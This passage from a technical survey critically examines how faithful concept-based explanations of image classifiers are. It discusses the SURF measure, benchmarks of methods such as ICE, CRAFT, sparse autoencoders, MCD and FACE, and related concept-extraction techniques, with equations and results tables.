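They argue that the inversion test and Yeh and colleagues' completeness score fail all three criteria. Both rebuild the full activations, and the completeness score adds a trained network with about a million parameters. Neither uses the importance numbers, and both compare only the top label or the score of one class.

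The simplicity requirement is the most debatable. *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes an interpretable surrogate as desirable but not required. That position is easier to defend, because a complex surrogate can show that the concept scores contain the information needed for a prediction, even if no person could extract it.

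### The SURF measure

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts each logit with a weighted sum. Let $u_{cj}$ be the score of class $c$'s concept $j$ in an image, after averaging over positions, and $\alpha_{cj}$ the importance shown to the user. The predicted logit is

$$\hat{g}_c = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_{cj}\,u_{cj} + b_c .$$

Suppose an explanation of the head $(2,1,0)$ lists the eye with importance 2 and the mouth with importance 1. The eye-only image $(2,0,2)$ has scores of 2 and 0, so SURF predicts a logit of 4, which is correct. If the explanation swaps the two importances by mistake, SURF predicts 2, whereas the inversion test gives 4 in both cases.

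SURF compares the predicted logits with the real ones over $n$ images and $C$ classes, and then does the same for the probabilities $p$ that softmax computes from them:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lvert g_{ic} - \hat{g}_{ic}\rvert, \qquad \mathrm{Err}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lvert p_{ic} - \hat{p}_{ic}\rvert .$$

The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to correct the prediction, so it lies between 0 and 1. Kumar and Ahuja use both this and the logit error because each has weaknesses. Logits have no fixed scale, and averaging over all classes dilutes an error in the predicted class. Probabilities are easier to interpret, but they depend so heavily on the top class that an explanation can score well without accounting for the other classes.

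At the last layer, SURF is closer to the inversion test than this contrast suggests. Let $r_c$ be the part of the averaged activations that class $c$'s concepts fail to rebuild, and let $\beta_{cj} = v_{cj}\cdot w_c$ be the exact weight of concept $j$. Then

$$g_c - \hat{g}_c = r_c \cdot w_c + \sum_{j=1}^{k} (\beta_{cj} - \alpha_{cj})\,u_{cj} .$$

The inversion test measures the error given by the residual term $r_c \cdot w_c$. SURF adds the sum, which is zero when the displayed importances equal the exact weights. Both methods therefore predict the same logits for an explanation with exact weights.

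This weakens the complaint that the inversion test is too complex. In the experiment below, Kumar and Ahuja count about 614,000 arithmetic operations per image for the inversion test and 200 for SURF, but multiplying each concept by the class weights in advance reduces the inversion test to the same weighted sum that SURF uses. The complaint does hold for completeness, because its trained network can't be simplified this way. The better objection to the inversion test is that it ignores the importances.

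### Randomising the explanation

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three artificial explanations. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

The perfect explanation has one concept per class. Kumar and Ahuja set the concept's direction to the class weights, $w_c/\lVert w_c\rVert$, and its importance to their length, $\lVert w_c\rVert$, so multiplying the concept's score by its importance gives the class logit. For a second explanation, they kept these directions but drew the importances at random between 0 and 1. For a third, they also drew the directions at random. A sound measure should give worse results as more of the explanation is random.

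| Explanation | Inversion: same top label | Inversion: probability error | SURF: same top label | SURF: probability error | Completeness network: same top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.000 | 9.0% |
| Random importances | 100% | 0.000 | 97.5% | 0.862 | 9.0% |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3% | 0.882 | 1.3% | 0.883 | 97.6% |

As expected, the inversion test still gives a perfect result when the importances are random.

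The completeness network did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. Its 9% accuracy on the perfect explanation must be a failure of training, because the concept scores determine every logit and a suitable network exists as long as the class weights are linearly independent. With random concepts, the network learned to pick the right label, but its logits were off by 168 on average. Both results show how much a trained surrogate can make an explanation look better or worse than it is.

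SURF passes the check, but the jump in probability error from 0 to 0.862 is less impressive than it looks. The true importances seem to be much larger than 1, because replacing them left the correct class's logit off by 83% on average. Shrinking all the logits makes the probabilities more even. Nearly equal probabilities would produce about the 0.883 error found for fully random explanations if the network usually gives its top class about 89%. If it spreads the remaining 11% evenly, dividing every logit by six would raise the error to about 0.86 without changing the order of the classes or the relative importance of any concept.

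The random importances changed the order of the logits as well as shrinking them: the rank correlation between the predicted and real logits fell from 1.00 to 0.13. The probability error alone can't distinguish scrambled importances from importances on the wrong scale. Shuffling the true importances between classes would be a cleaner test because it would keep their average size.

Shrinkage may also explain why the top label stayed the same. Kumar and Ahuja trained the network with label smoothing, which encourages it to give all the wrong classes similar, low logits. If only the right class has a positive logit, multiplying each logit by a random positive number still leaves that class with the highest logit. The top label is therefore a poor test of the importances here, as Kumar and Ahuja conclude from the same result.

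### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven extraction methods, with five concepts per class, on the same Caltech-101 network. Besides ICE, CRAFT and Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP, they tested CDISCO (which uses the singular value decomposition), a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept as a subspace spanned by several directions. The bottom row of the table repeats SURF's results for random concepts and importances, for comparison.

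| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation | Same top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Random | 0.883 | 3.17 | 0.00 | 1.3% |

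Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, not even the autoencoder. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO all have a larger logit error than random concepts, and CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as that of random concepts. Yet ICE and CRAFT usually give the right label, so their concepts clearly carry information about the class.

The ranking changes somewhat with the network. On two older convolutional networks, VGG11 and Inception-V3, the autoencoder again had the lowest errors. Its probability errors were 0.567 on VGG11 and 0.226 on Inception-V3, compared with 0.616 and 0.595 for ICE. But on VGG11, ICE matched the network's top label 93.7% of the time and the autoencoder only 62.4%, so a user who cares mainly about the predicted label might prefer ICE there.

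Kumar and Ahuja also tried two tasks other than object classification. In one, a MobileNetV2 predicted which attributes were present in photographs of celebrities. MCD did best, with a logit error of 2.83 and the same prediction as the network 96.6% of the time. The autoencoder matched 81.9% of the network's predictions and ICE 76.1%, while CDISCO and ConceptSHAP were near the 50% expected by chance. In the other task, a vision transformer estimated people's ages. The autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. For comparison, the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years. ICE and CRAFT could not be used because the transformer has negative activations.

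### Importances that are not weights

CRAFT matched only 19.6% of the attribute answers, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The likely reason is that SURF multiplies scores by importances, but CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which aren't meant to be used as multipliers. Sobol indices and NMF scores are never negative, so their weighted sum isn't either, and the surrogate always predicts "present" unless the bias is strongly negative. If the network predicts "present" for about a fifth of the attributes, this alone would give about 20% agreement.

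The image with two units of eye and two of mouth shows the same problem. For the head $(2,1,0)$, the Sobol indices are 0.8 and 0.2, so SURF predicts $0.8\times2 + 0.2\times2 = 2$, but the true logit is 6. For the head $(1,-1,0)$, both indices are 0.5 and SURF again predicts 2, but the true logit is 0. The concepts reconstruct this image exactly, so all of the error comes from using the indices as weights.

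ConceptSHAP has a similar disadvantage. Its importances are Shapley values, which divide the completeness score among the concepts and need not be on the scale of a logit. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set each direction's importance to its exact weight for the class. Part of the gap between CRAFT and MCD may therefore reflect the choice of importance measure. Giving every method with invertible scores its exact weights would show how much of the gap comes from the concepts.

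If CRAFT shows people a score and an importance for each concept, many will probably assume that a concept with twice the importance adds twice as much to the class score, and the SURF benchmark correctly penalises importances that don't work this way. But a Sobol ranking that fails the test can still be right, even though people can't use the indices to calculate the class score.

Implementation may also explain some of the poor results. Kumar and Ahuja had to rewrite CDISCO's gradient calculation because the published code lacked it, and they used a corrected third-party version of ConceptSHAP. CDISCO's 0.2% agreement on Caltech-101 is below the 1% expected from guessing, so an error or a mismatch of scale is more plausible than a complete absence of useful concepts.

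### Scoring a class with concepts from other images

Kumar and Ahuja offer two reasons for the large errors. First, most of the methods fit each class's concepts only on images of that class, but SURF uses them to predict the class's logit for every image. Second, most methods don't require the concepts to account fully for the logits, or do so only by including a residual that users can't interpret. Kumar and Ahuja set this residual to zero for MCD and HU-MCD.

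Class-specific concepts can predict the wrong logit for images from other classes. For example, a class might have one concept, the eye $e = (1,0,1)$, and weights $(1,-1,0)$. On the class's own image $(2,0,2)$, the concept score is 2 and the exact weight is 1, so the predicted logit of 2 is correct. The image $(0,2,2)$, from another class, contains only a mouth, but least squares still gives the eye a score of 1 because eyes and mouths share the third channel. SURF therefore predicts a logit of 1, but the true logit is −2.

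For each Caltech-101 image, 100 of the 101 logits depend on concepts that ICE or CRAFT fitted to other classes. Kumar and Ahuja treat this as a defect of the methods, but whether it is one depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of which parts of an ambulance raise the ambulance logit doesn't use the piano concepts, and the benchmark doesn't separately report the error for an image's own class. Explaining why the network chose "ambulance" over "police van" does require an accurate account of the police van logit.

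One could also answer that second question without using concepts on unfamiliar images, by scoring the ambulance on its own concepts only and multiplying those scores by each concept's exact weight for every class. Rebuilding the activations once and running the original head does the same thing. This would still test all 101 logits, and it would show whether ICE's and CRAFT's errors come mainly from using the wrong class's concepts.

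The autoencoder avoids the problem because it learns one dictionary from images of all classes. Kumar and Ahuja gave it 505 concepts, five for each of the 101 classes, with five active at a time. This equalises the total number of concepts, but it doesn't show whether the autoencoder did better because of how it learns or because its concepts are shared. NMF with 505 shared concepts would be the natural comparison. Sharing alone isn't enough, since ConceptSHAP also shares its concepts and did badly.

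### Adding more concepts

Researchers can use SURF to choose $k$, the number of concepts, which they have often set by convention, for instance at 10 for ICE. Kumar and Ahuja repeated the Caltech-101 test with increasing $k$. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing $k$ at that point. The autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the two errors.

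ICE's result seems to conflict with the inversion test, where Zhang and colleagues found that more concepts gave better fidelity. However, they measured score error only for the correct class, using concepts fitted to images of that class. Extra concepts can make that class's logit more accurate without helping on images of other classes.

HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts. The original evidence that HU-MCD was better came from a removal test, so the choice of measure here changes which method looks better.

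Comparing methods by their number of concepts also favors MCD and HU-MCD. A concept with four dimensions needs four scores and four weights in SURF's formula, while an NMF concept needs one of each. Kumar and Ahuja say that subspaces explain more of the model with the same number of concepts, but reproducing the logit then requires combining more numbers. They object to this kind of hidden complexity in other surrogates. Plotting the error against the number of displayed values would make the comparison fairer.

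### A perfect score for the head's own weights

The perfect explanation in the randomisation check has a SURF error of zero with a single concept per class, so it is better than every method in the benchmark on both faithfulness and simplicity. But it explains almost nothing. The concept for "ambulance" is the direction that the network uses to compute the ambulance logit. The images that activate it most strongly would mostly be ambulances, so people would presumably name it "ambulance". The explanation would then be that the network predicts "ambulance" because the image scores high on the "ambulance" concept, with no mention of wheels, sirens or stripes.

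Kumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that using the original model as its own explanation trivially achieves complete faithfulness. The 2026 version likewise stresses that the benchmark does not measure interpretability and that researchers should report SURF alongside an interpretability analysis. This limitation matters most when someone uses SURF to choose between methods or to train concepts, because SURF gives no reason to prefer five recognisable parts to one copy of the class weights.

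This explanation would also pass matching and naming tests, since people would easily recognise "ambulance". Only a test of what people learn about the classifier beyond its class labels could rule it out.

### Whether people can do the calculation

For the Caltech-101 network, SURF's formula has 505 terms, five for each class, followed by a softmax, which is too much for anyone to compute in their head. A person might instead add up the few largest contributions for two or three likely classes, or look at the photograph and ignore the numbers. SURF measures how well a reader would do if they computed the whole formula. Whether a lower SURF error helps real readers is an open question.

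The closest experiment with people is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses in such tests. Participants' ratings of explanations that combined several methods were among the highest, but these explanations didn't clearly improve their predictions. *ConSim* runs a similar test on concept explanations, using language models instead of people. It presents this as the first use of such tests for concepts, although Fel and colleagues had already run one with people in *CRAFT*.

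### Only the last layer

Kumar and Ahuja concede that SURF doesn't apply to intermediate layers, where the relation between concepts and logits isn't linear, and they leave that extension to future work. This limits SURF to the last layer, which needs the least explaining. The restriction is convenient, though, because the exact weights are available there and any error must come from the residual or from importances that differ from those weights.

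At an earlier layer, a weighted sum could fail even with the best possible concepts and importances, because the head combines concepts in ways that no sum can express. Suppose a network recognises a face only when eyes and a mouth occur together. No fixed pair of weights gives a logit of 0 for eyes alone and for a mouth alone, and a positive logit for both together. A surrogate that allowed such combinations would fit better but would be harder to follow, so researchers would have to decide how much complexity a reader can handle before measuring faithfulness at that layer.

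## Training the concepts to preserve predictions

Standard extraction methods choose concepts that reconstruct the activations, and researchers check the predictions afterwards. Researchers can instead run the head $g$ during extraction and adjust the concepts until they also preserve its output.

One result suggests that the concepts themselves have to change to preserve predictions. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) fitted PCA, NMF, k-means and two kinds of autoencoder to a ResNet-50, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. They then trained new heads to predict the network's outputs from the concept scores. The new heads reduced the output error by at most about 9%, so most of the missing information was probably not in the scores.

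### Concepts that suffice for the label

Yeh and colleagues train concepts for completeness, which measures how well the concept scores predict the right class. They freeze the network and adjust the CAVs, together with the small network $\psi$ that turns the scores $s(x)$ back into activations. With $p_y$ for the probability that the head gives to the true label $y$, the objective is

$$\max_{V,\psi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}\big(\psi(s(x_i))\big) + R(V).$$

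The term $R$ is meant to make the concepts interpretable:

$$R(V) = \frac{\lambda_1}{kK}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{a \in T_j} a\cdot v_j \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} v_i\cdot v_j .$$

Here $T_j$ contains the $K$ image patches whose activations are closest to $v_j$. The first part rewards coherence, meaning that a concept lies close to its best examples. The second part penalises concepts that resemble each other.

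Many sets of directions can be equally complete, so $R$ is used to choose between them. In the example of eyes and mouths, with all vectors scaled to length one and $K = 1$, the eye and mouth directions have an average coherence of 1 and a similarity of 0.5, compared with 0.75 and 0 for PCA's "eye plus mouth" and "eye minus mouth". $R$ therefore favours the eye and mouth directions only if $\lambda_1$ is more than twice $\lambda_2$, and the analyst sets both weights.

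Yeh and colleagues tested the method on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. For each method, eight people looked at the patches closest to each of five concepts and named the shape the patches had in common. On average they found all 5 relevant shapes with the trained concepts, 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE. The test favours training on labels, since a method that only rebuilds activations does not select for the relevant shapes. Agreement between people differed less (5.0 concepts out of 5, against 4.75 for k-means), so the trained concepts were mainly more relevant to the labels rather than easier to recognise.

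On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, they trained 70 concepts for all classes together and then deleted 17 near-duplicates. The penalty on similar concepts evidently wasn't enough to keep them apart. Training without the completeness term gave much lower completeness, as expected, because that term optimizes the score being measured.

Like the completeness score, the objective is based on the true labels, not on the network's own predictions.

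### FACE

FACE (faithful automatic concept extraction) uses the network's own output instead of the label. It adds a penalty to NMF:

$$\min_{U,V \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

The head computes the class probabilities $p$ from the original activations and $q$ from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and grows when $q$ gives too little probability to classes that $p$ favours.

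At the last layer, the gradient of the penalty with respect to a rebuilt row is

$$\sum_c (q_c - p_c)\,w_c .$$

Gradient descent moves the row towards the weights of classes whose probability is too low and away from those whose probability is too high. Errors perpendicular to all the class weights do not affect the penalty.

For example, suppose one channel responds to grass and another to a dog's face, and two images have the activations $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With only one concept, keeping the grass channel gives a squared error of 1 and keeping the face channel gives 9, so NMF keeps the grass. Now let the dog logit be $4a_2 - 2$, where $a_2$ is the face channel, and let the only other class have a logit of 0. Dropping the face lowers the second image's dog probability from 88% to 12%, a KL divergence of 1.52. Keeping the face becomes the better choice only if $0.5 + 1.52\lambda > 4.5$,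 which requires a penalty weight of $\lambda > 2.6$.

#### Fitting the concepts

*FACE* describes the following procedure:

1. Take images of one class that the network classifies correctly, cut them into 64-pixel crops, and average each crop's activations over positions, as CRAFT does.
2. Fill $U$ and $V$ with non-negative starting values based on an SVD.
3. Rebuild the activations, run the head, and compute the gradient of the whole loss.
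4. Take a small step against the gradient and set any negative entries of $U$ and $V$ to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss changes by less than 0.001.

This is projected gradient descent. The multiplicative updates for NMF don't work here because the penalty depends on the head. The paper argues that the procedure converges to a stationary point if the steps are small enough. However, the proof doesn't cover Adam, the optimiser used in the experiments, which rescales each step.

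#### What Pinsker's inequality guarantees

Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart the two sets of probabilities can be:

$$\sum_c \lvert p_c - q_c\rvert \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)} .$$

FACE's average divergence for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet was 0.220, which gives a bound of 0.66, so on average at most a third of the probability can have moved between classes.

This doesn't guarantee that the top label stays the same. If the probabilities of two classes change from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the label flips, but the divergence is only 0.08. An image's label stays the same if the top class leads by more than that image's bound.

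The inequality holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to ICE and CRAFT once someone has measured their divergence. It doesn't guarantee that FACE will reach a small divergence, or that the concepts will work on new images. The divergence is computed from the rebuilt activations and the original head, so, like the inversion test, it doesn't depend on the importance scores that a user sees.

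*FACE* also claims that the penalty makes the softmax behave almost linearly around the rebuilt activations. This doesn't follow, because if $q$ equals $p$ exactly, the softmax is just as curved there as at the original activations.

#### Reconstruction and predictions

The experiments used 25 concepts per class on ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and four attributes from CelebA (portraits of celebrities). Each cell gives the reconstruction error and then the KL divergence, and lower is better for both.

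| Dataset and network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.296 / 0.359 | 0.451 / 0.240 | 0.497 / 0.220 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.117 / 0.469 | 0.191 / 0.400 | 0.180 / 0.221 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.308 / 0.596 | 0.457 / 0.600 | 0.462 / 0.458 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.111 / 0.631 | 0.192 / 0.793 | 0.166 / 0.296 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.148 / 0.212 | 0.498 / 0.110 | 0.375 / 0.021 |
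| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.135 / 0.121 | 0.247 / 0.160 | 0.156 / 0.022 |

In the first row, the better a method reconstructs the activations, the worse it preserves the predictions. This pattern is less clear in the other rows. ICE and CRAFT have almost the same divergence on COCO with ResNet-34, despite very different reconstruction errors. With MobileNetV2, CRAFT is worse than ICE on both measures for COCO and CelebA. FACE has the lowest divergence in every row.

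The errors of ICE and CRAFT are probably not comparable. Both methods use plain NMF, so with 25 concepts and the same $A$ they should reach nearly the same error, but CRAFT's is 52% higher in the first row. ICE normally factorises single positions, while CRAFT factorises the averages of crops, which could explain the gap because the error is a mean squared difference per entry and so depends on the scale of the activations. If the two methods factorised different data, their divergences may not be comparable either.

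FACE has a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six comparisons. CRAFT minimises only that error, while FACE adds a penalty, which shouldn't lower the error if both methods find the best solution for the same $A$. Both use the same kind of rows, so something else must have differed, possibly the solvers, the starting values or the data.

Kůr and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that accurate reconstruction generally conflicts with preserving predictions. The output error is at most the reconstruction error multiplied by a constant that depends on the head's weights. On ResNet-50, the output error was about a quarter of this limit for activations just before the final linear layer, and about a tenth for those after the last convolutional stage. These fractions hardly changed with the method or $k$, so the output error fell roughly in proportion to the reconstruction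 error.

#### Does the penalty make the difference?

For ImageNet and COCO, the penalty strength was $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. If both terms of the loss are averages, the penalty adds about 0.000002 to a loss of about 0.25, far below the change of 0.001 at which the fitting stops.

A sweep over $\lambda$ on ImageNet with ResNet-34 supports the suspicion that such a small penalty does nothing. The divergence was 0.302 at every value tested from $10^{-25}$, which effectively switches the penalty off, to $10^{-5}$. It was higher at every larger value tested, for instance 0.420 at 0.1 and 1.744 at $10^5$. The paper doesn't explain why 0.302 differs from the 0.220 in its main results.

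The rise shows that the fitting didn't find the best solutions, because at an exact minimum a heavier penalty on divergence can never increase it. *FACE* attributes the problem to the difficulty of matching probabilities over many classes. Starting values also matter a great deal. For one ImageNet class, the divergence was 1.49 with random starting values and 0.09 with SVD-based ones.

Other results suggest that the penalty helps. Replacing the KL divergence with the squared error of the logits raised the final divergence on ImageNet from 0.220 to 0.315, which shouldn't happen if the penalty has no effect. On CelebA, where $\lambda$ was $10^5$ and there were only four classes, FACE's divergence with ResNet-34 was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT. So the penalty probably works when it is strong and there are few classes. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, FACE's advantage over CRAFT was only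 8%, which could come from the solver. Reporting FACE with $\lambda = 0$ beside the main results would help separate the penalty's effect from the solver's.

#### Removal scores

*FACE* ranks concepts by their Sobol indices in its accuracy-based removal tests. Higher scores are better for both deletion and insertion. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the deletion scores were 0.891 for FACE, 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. The insertion scores, in the same order, were 0.969, 0.932 and 0.908. On CelebA, where the penalty was strongest, FACE scored only slightly higher than CRAFT on deletion (0.635 against 0.604).

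Both scores rose steeply between 5 and 25 concepts on ImageNet and COCO, then levelled off. Penalties of about $10^3$ or more lowered the scores on these two datasets, while CelebA's scores kept improving up to about $10^5$. Even extreme penalties did little harm to the scores for some ImageNet classes, such as parachutes. The researchers used these scores to choose $\lambda$ but reported no similar tuning for ICE or CRAFT, which gives FACE some advantage.

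An explanation containing almost no information could do just as well on these tests. All the images belong to one class, and the network classifies all of them correctly. The right class therefore has the highest logit in every image, and with a linear head it also has the highest logit for the average of their activations. A single concept pointing along this average, with the same score in every image, would keep accuracy at 100%. By comparison, CRAFT preserved only 40% of the predictions for COCO's "train" class.

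Suppose that deleting this one concept made every prediction wrong, and that the other 24 concepts were empty. The explanation would score 0.98 for insertion, 0.96 for deletion and 0.96 on the Gini index, which *FACE* uses to measure how far importance is concentrated in a few concepts. FACE's Gini scores with ResNet-34 were 0.895 on ImageNet and 0.947 on COCO. These results would look much the same if FACE relied on one class-wide concept, but they don't show that it does.

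#### What people might make of the concepts

No human study has evaluated FACE, and the paper acknowledges that the penalty's effect on interpretability is unknown. The paper's examples suggest that FACE's concepts can be surprising. For "gray hair", CRAFT highlights hair and ICE the forehead, but FACE highlights facial features. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept is the head, and FACE's is the fur on the body.

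*FACE* concludes that the network relies on facial features to recognise grey hair. This is plausible, since wrinkles and grey hair often occur together, but the example doesn't establish it. Hiding the face in some portraits and the hair in others would test the claim without using any of the three methods. If the claim is right, the unexpected concept is more useful because it reveals a shortcut that a neat "hair" concept would hide.

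Twenty-five concepts per class is also far more than the five that people saw at a time in Zhang and colleagues' matching experiment.

### A larger comparison

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) retested FACE on 500 ImageNet classes. Bhusal also led the work on FACE. FACE again had the best deletion score (0.939), ahead of CRAFT (0.808) and ICE (0.545). It also ranked first on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

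Akash and colleagues' own method, language-anchored decomposition (LAD), came close on ImageNet with a deletion score of 0.902, although it doesn't train on the network's output. A language model proposes 25 phrases per class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, then rates how well each phrase fits each position. LAD uses these ratings as $U$, keeps them fixed, and finds the $V$ that best rebuilds the activations. When they learned $U$ as well, which amounts to ordinary NMF, the score fell to 0.507.

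A method can therefore get high removal scores without a penalty on the output. LAD even beat FACE on photographs of the retina (0.954 against 0.863). On the small network MobileNetV3-Large, FACE preserved only 85.6% of the predictions, although it was designed to preserve them. LAD preserved 99.9% and CRAFT 83.9%.

Akash and colleagues attribute FACE's lead in deletion to its ability to use any direction that affects the decision, "including non-interpretable ones", but they didn't test this with people. LAD's concept names may also be wrong, because LAD scores new images using only $V$, without CLIP. In photographs of skin lesions, for example, the concept "fluid filled" highlighted the rim of the lesion.

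### Directions whose removal leaves the classifier undecided

The output can also guide the choice of directions when there is no reconstruction error. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a method that learns as many perpendicular directions as the layer has channels. Together these directions reconstruct any activation exactly, so the method only has to choose a rotation. Each direction $v_i$ has a threshold $b_i$ above which its concept counts as present, and the method looks for a rotation in which only one or a few concepts are present at each position.

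Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (2024), add a term based on the classifier. They assume that if the directions capture what the network uses, removing the concepts that are present should leave it unable to decide:

1. At each position, compute $d_i = v_i\cdot a - b_i$, which is positive when concept $i$ is present.
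2. Remove the concepts that are present by setting $a' = a - \sum_i \sigma(5d_i)\,d_i\,v_i$, where the sigmoid $\sigma$ is near 1 for clearly positive values and near 0 for clearly negative ones.
3. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and reward a high entropy, which is greatest when all classes are equally likely.

This term can't identify concepts by itself. At a ReLU layer, the original channels with thresholds of zero would nearly satisfy it, because removing everything leaves almost no activation and therefore little evidence for any class. The requirement that few concepts be present at once has to rule out such solutions.

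Doumanoglou and colleagues evaluated the directions by how well their active regions overlapped with concepts that people had labelled in images, but did not have people judge the directions themselves. Their main measure is the number of different labelled concepts the directions detect, averaged over all thresholds for the overlap. The classifier term raised this number by 45.8% for a ResNet-50 that recognises actions, 11.6% for a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes, and 3% or less for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

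Much of the improvement came from concepts that resemble the networks' own classes. At a fixed overlap threshold, the number of different actions detected in the action network rose from 73 to 120, while textures fell from 39 to 25. In the scene network, detected scenes rose from 110 to 135 and objects fell from 53 to 46. Doumanoglou and colleagues think this plausibly matches what the networks do. But a "kitchen" direction has the same weakness as using the head's own weights as concepts, and the measure doesn't score more informative concepts, such as stoves and sinks, any higher.

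A later paper by Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular and learns two for each concept. One is used to detect the concept, and the other describes how the activations change when more of it is present. The two can differ, for example when a classifier cancels noise by using $(1,-1)$ to detect a concept that lies along $(1,0)$.

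The classifier term also changes. The method now moves each activation to a point on every detector's decision boundary, and again rewards an uncertain prediction. One version moves the activation to the nearest such point and is meant to favor interpretability. The other moves it only along the directions that describe the concepts, and gives up some interpretability for more influence on the predictions. On artificial data with three concepts, the method recovered both kinds of direction almost perfectly, although the data followed the same linear model that the method assumes.

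## Subspaces and sparse autoencoders

Running the head during extraction changes which directions a method picks, but each concept is usually still one direction, and each class has at most a few dozen concepts. Two other approaches change the form of the explanation. The first represents a concept as a subspace spanning many directions. The second keeps each concept as a single direction but uses thousands of concepts, with only a few active at each position of an image.

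### Concepts with many dimensions

Fur can be long or short, pale or dark. A single direction records how much fur is present, while a subspace can also record what kind. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, look for such subspaces in the last convolutional layer:

1. Take the activation vectors at random positions in a set of images, for instance those of one class.
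2. Write each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible.
3. Group the vectors that rely on one another in these combinations.
4. Run PCA on each group and keep as many directions as the group seems to need.

Steps 2 and 3 make up a technique called sparse subspace clustering. Unlike k-means, it doesn't depend on the distance between vectors. In the example of eyes and mouths, k-means separated a weak face from a strong one, but sparse subspace clustering should put them together because one vector is exactly twice the other.

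Let the columns of $V_j$ be the directions kept for concept $j$. The concept now has a list of scores $u_j$, one per direction, and each activation vector splits into

$$a = \sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j u_j + r ,$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to every subspace. At the last layer, concept $j$ contributes $(V_j \bar{u}_j)\cdot w_c$ to the logit. This is the same split as for single directions, except that MCD displays the leftover part $r$ as an extra concept, so the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the logit. For one police van, Vielhaben and colleagues could roughly name the five concepts as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. The leftover part covered mainly the background and was the only one to lower the logit.

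The split is unique only if no subspace overlaps with the space that the others span together. Vielhaben and colleagues assume only that no two subspaces overlap, which isn't enough. For example, the eye, the mouth and "eye plus mouth" are three different directions, but a face could be represented by the third alone or by the sum of the first two. With a few hundred dimensions out of 2,048, this ambiguity is probably rare in practice.

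#### Fewer concepts but more numbers

Vielhaben and colleagues measure completeness by how much of the class weights the subspaces contain. If $w_c^{\perp}$ is the part of $w_c$ perpendicular to all of them, then

$$\eta_c = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_c^{\perp}\rVert^2}{\lVert w_c\rVert^2} .$$

This differs from Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, which depends on accuracy. On a ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach $\eta_c = 0.5$, while PCA needed 146.7. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD is far more concise.

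MCD reduces the number of concepts but not the amount of information in them. Its subspaces had 44.2 dimensions on average, so 4.8 of them hold about 212 scores, compared with PCA's 147. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a single concept with all 2,048 dimensions would have perfect completeness but explain nothing. They label the PCA baseline "ICE", but the comparison omits NMF, which Zhang and colleagues recommended for ICE.

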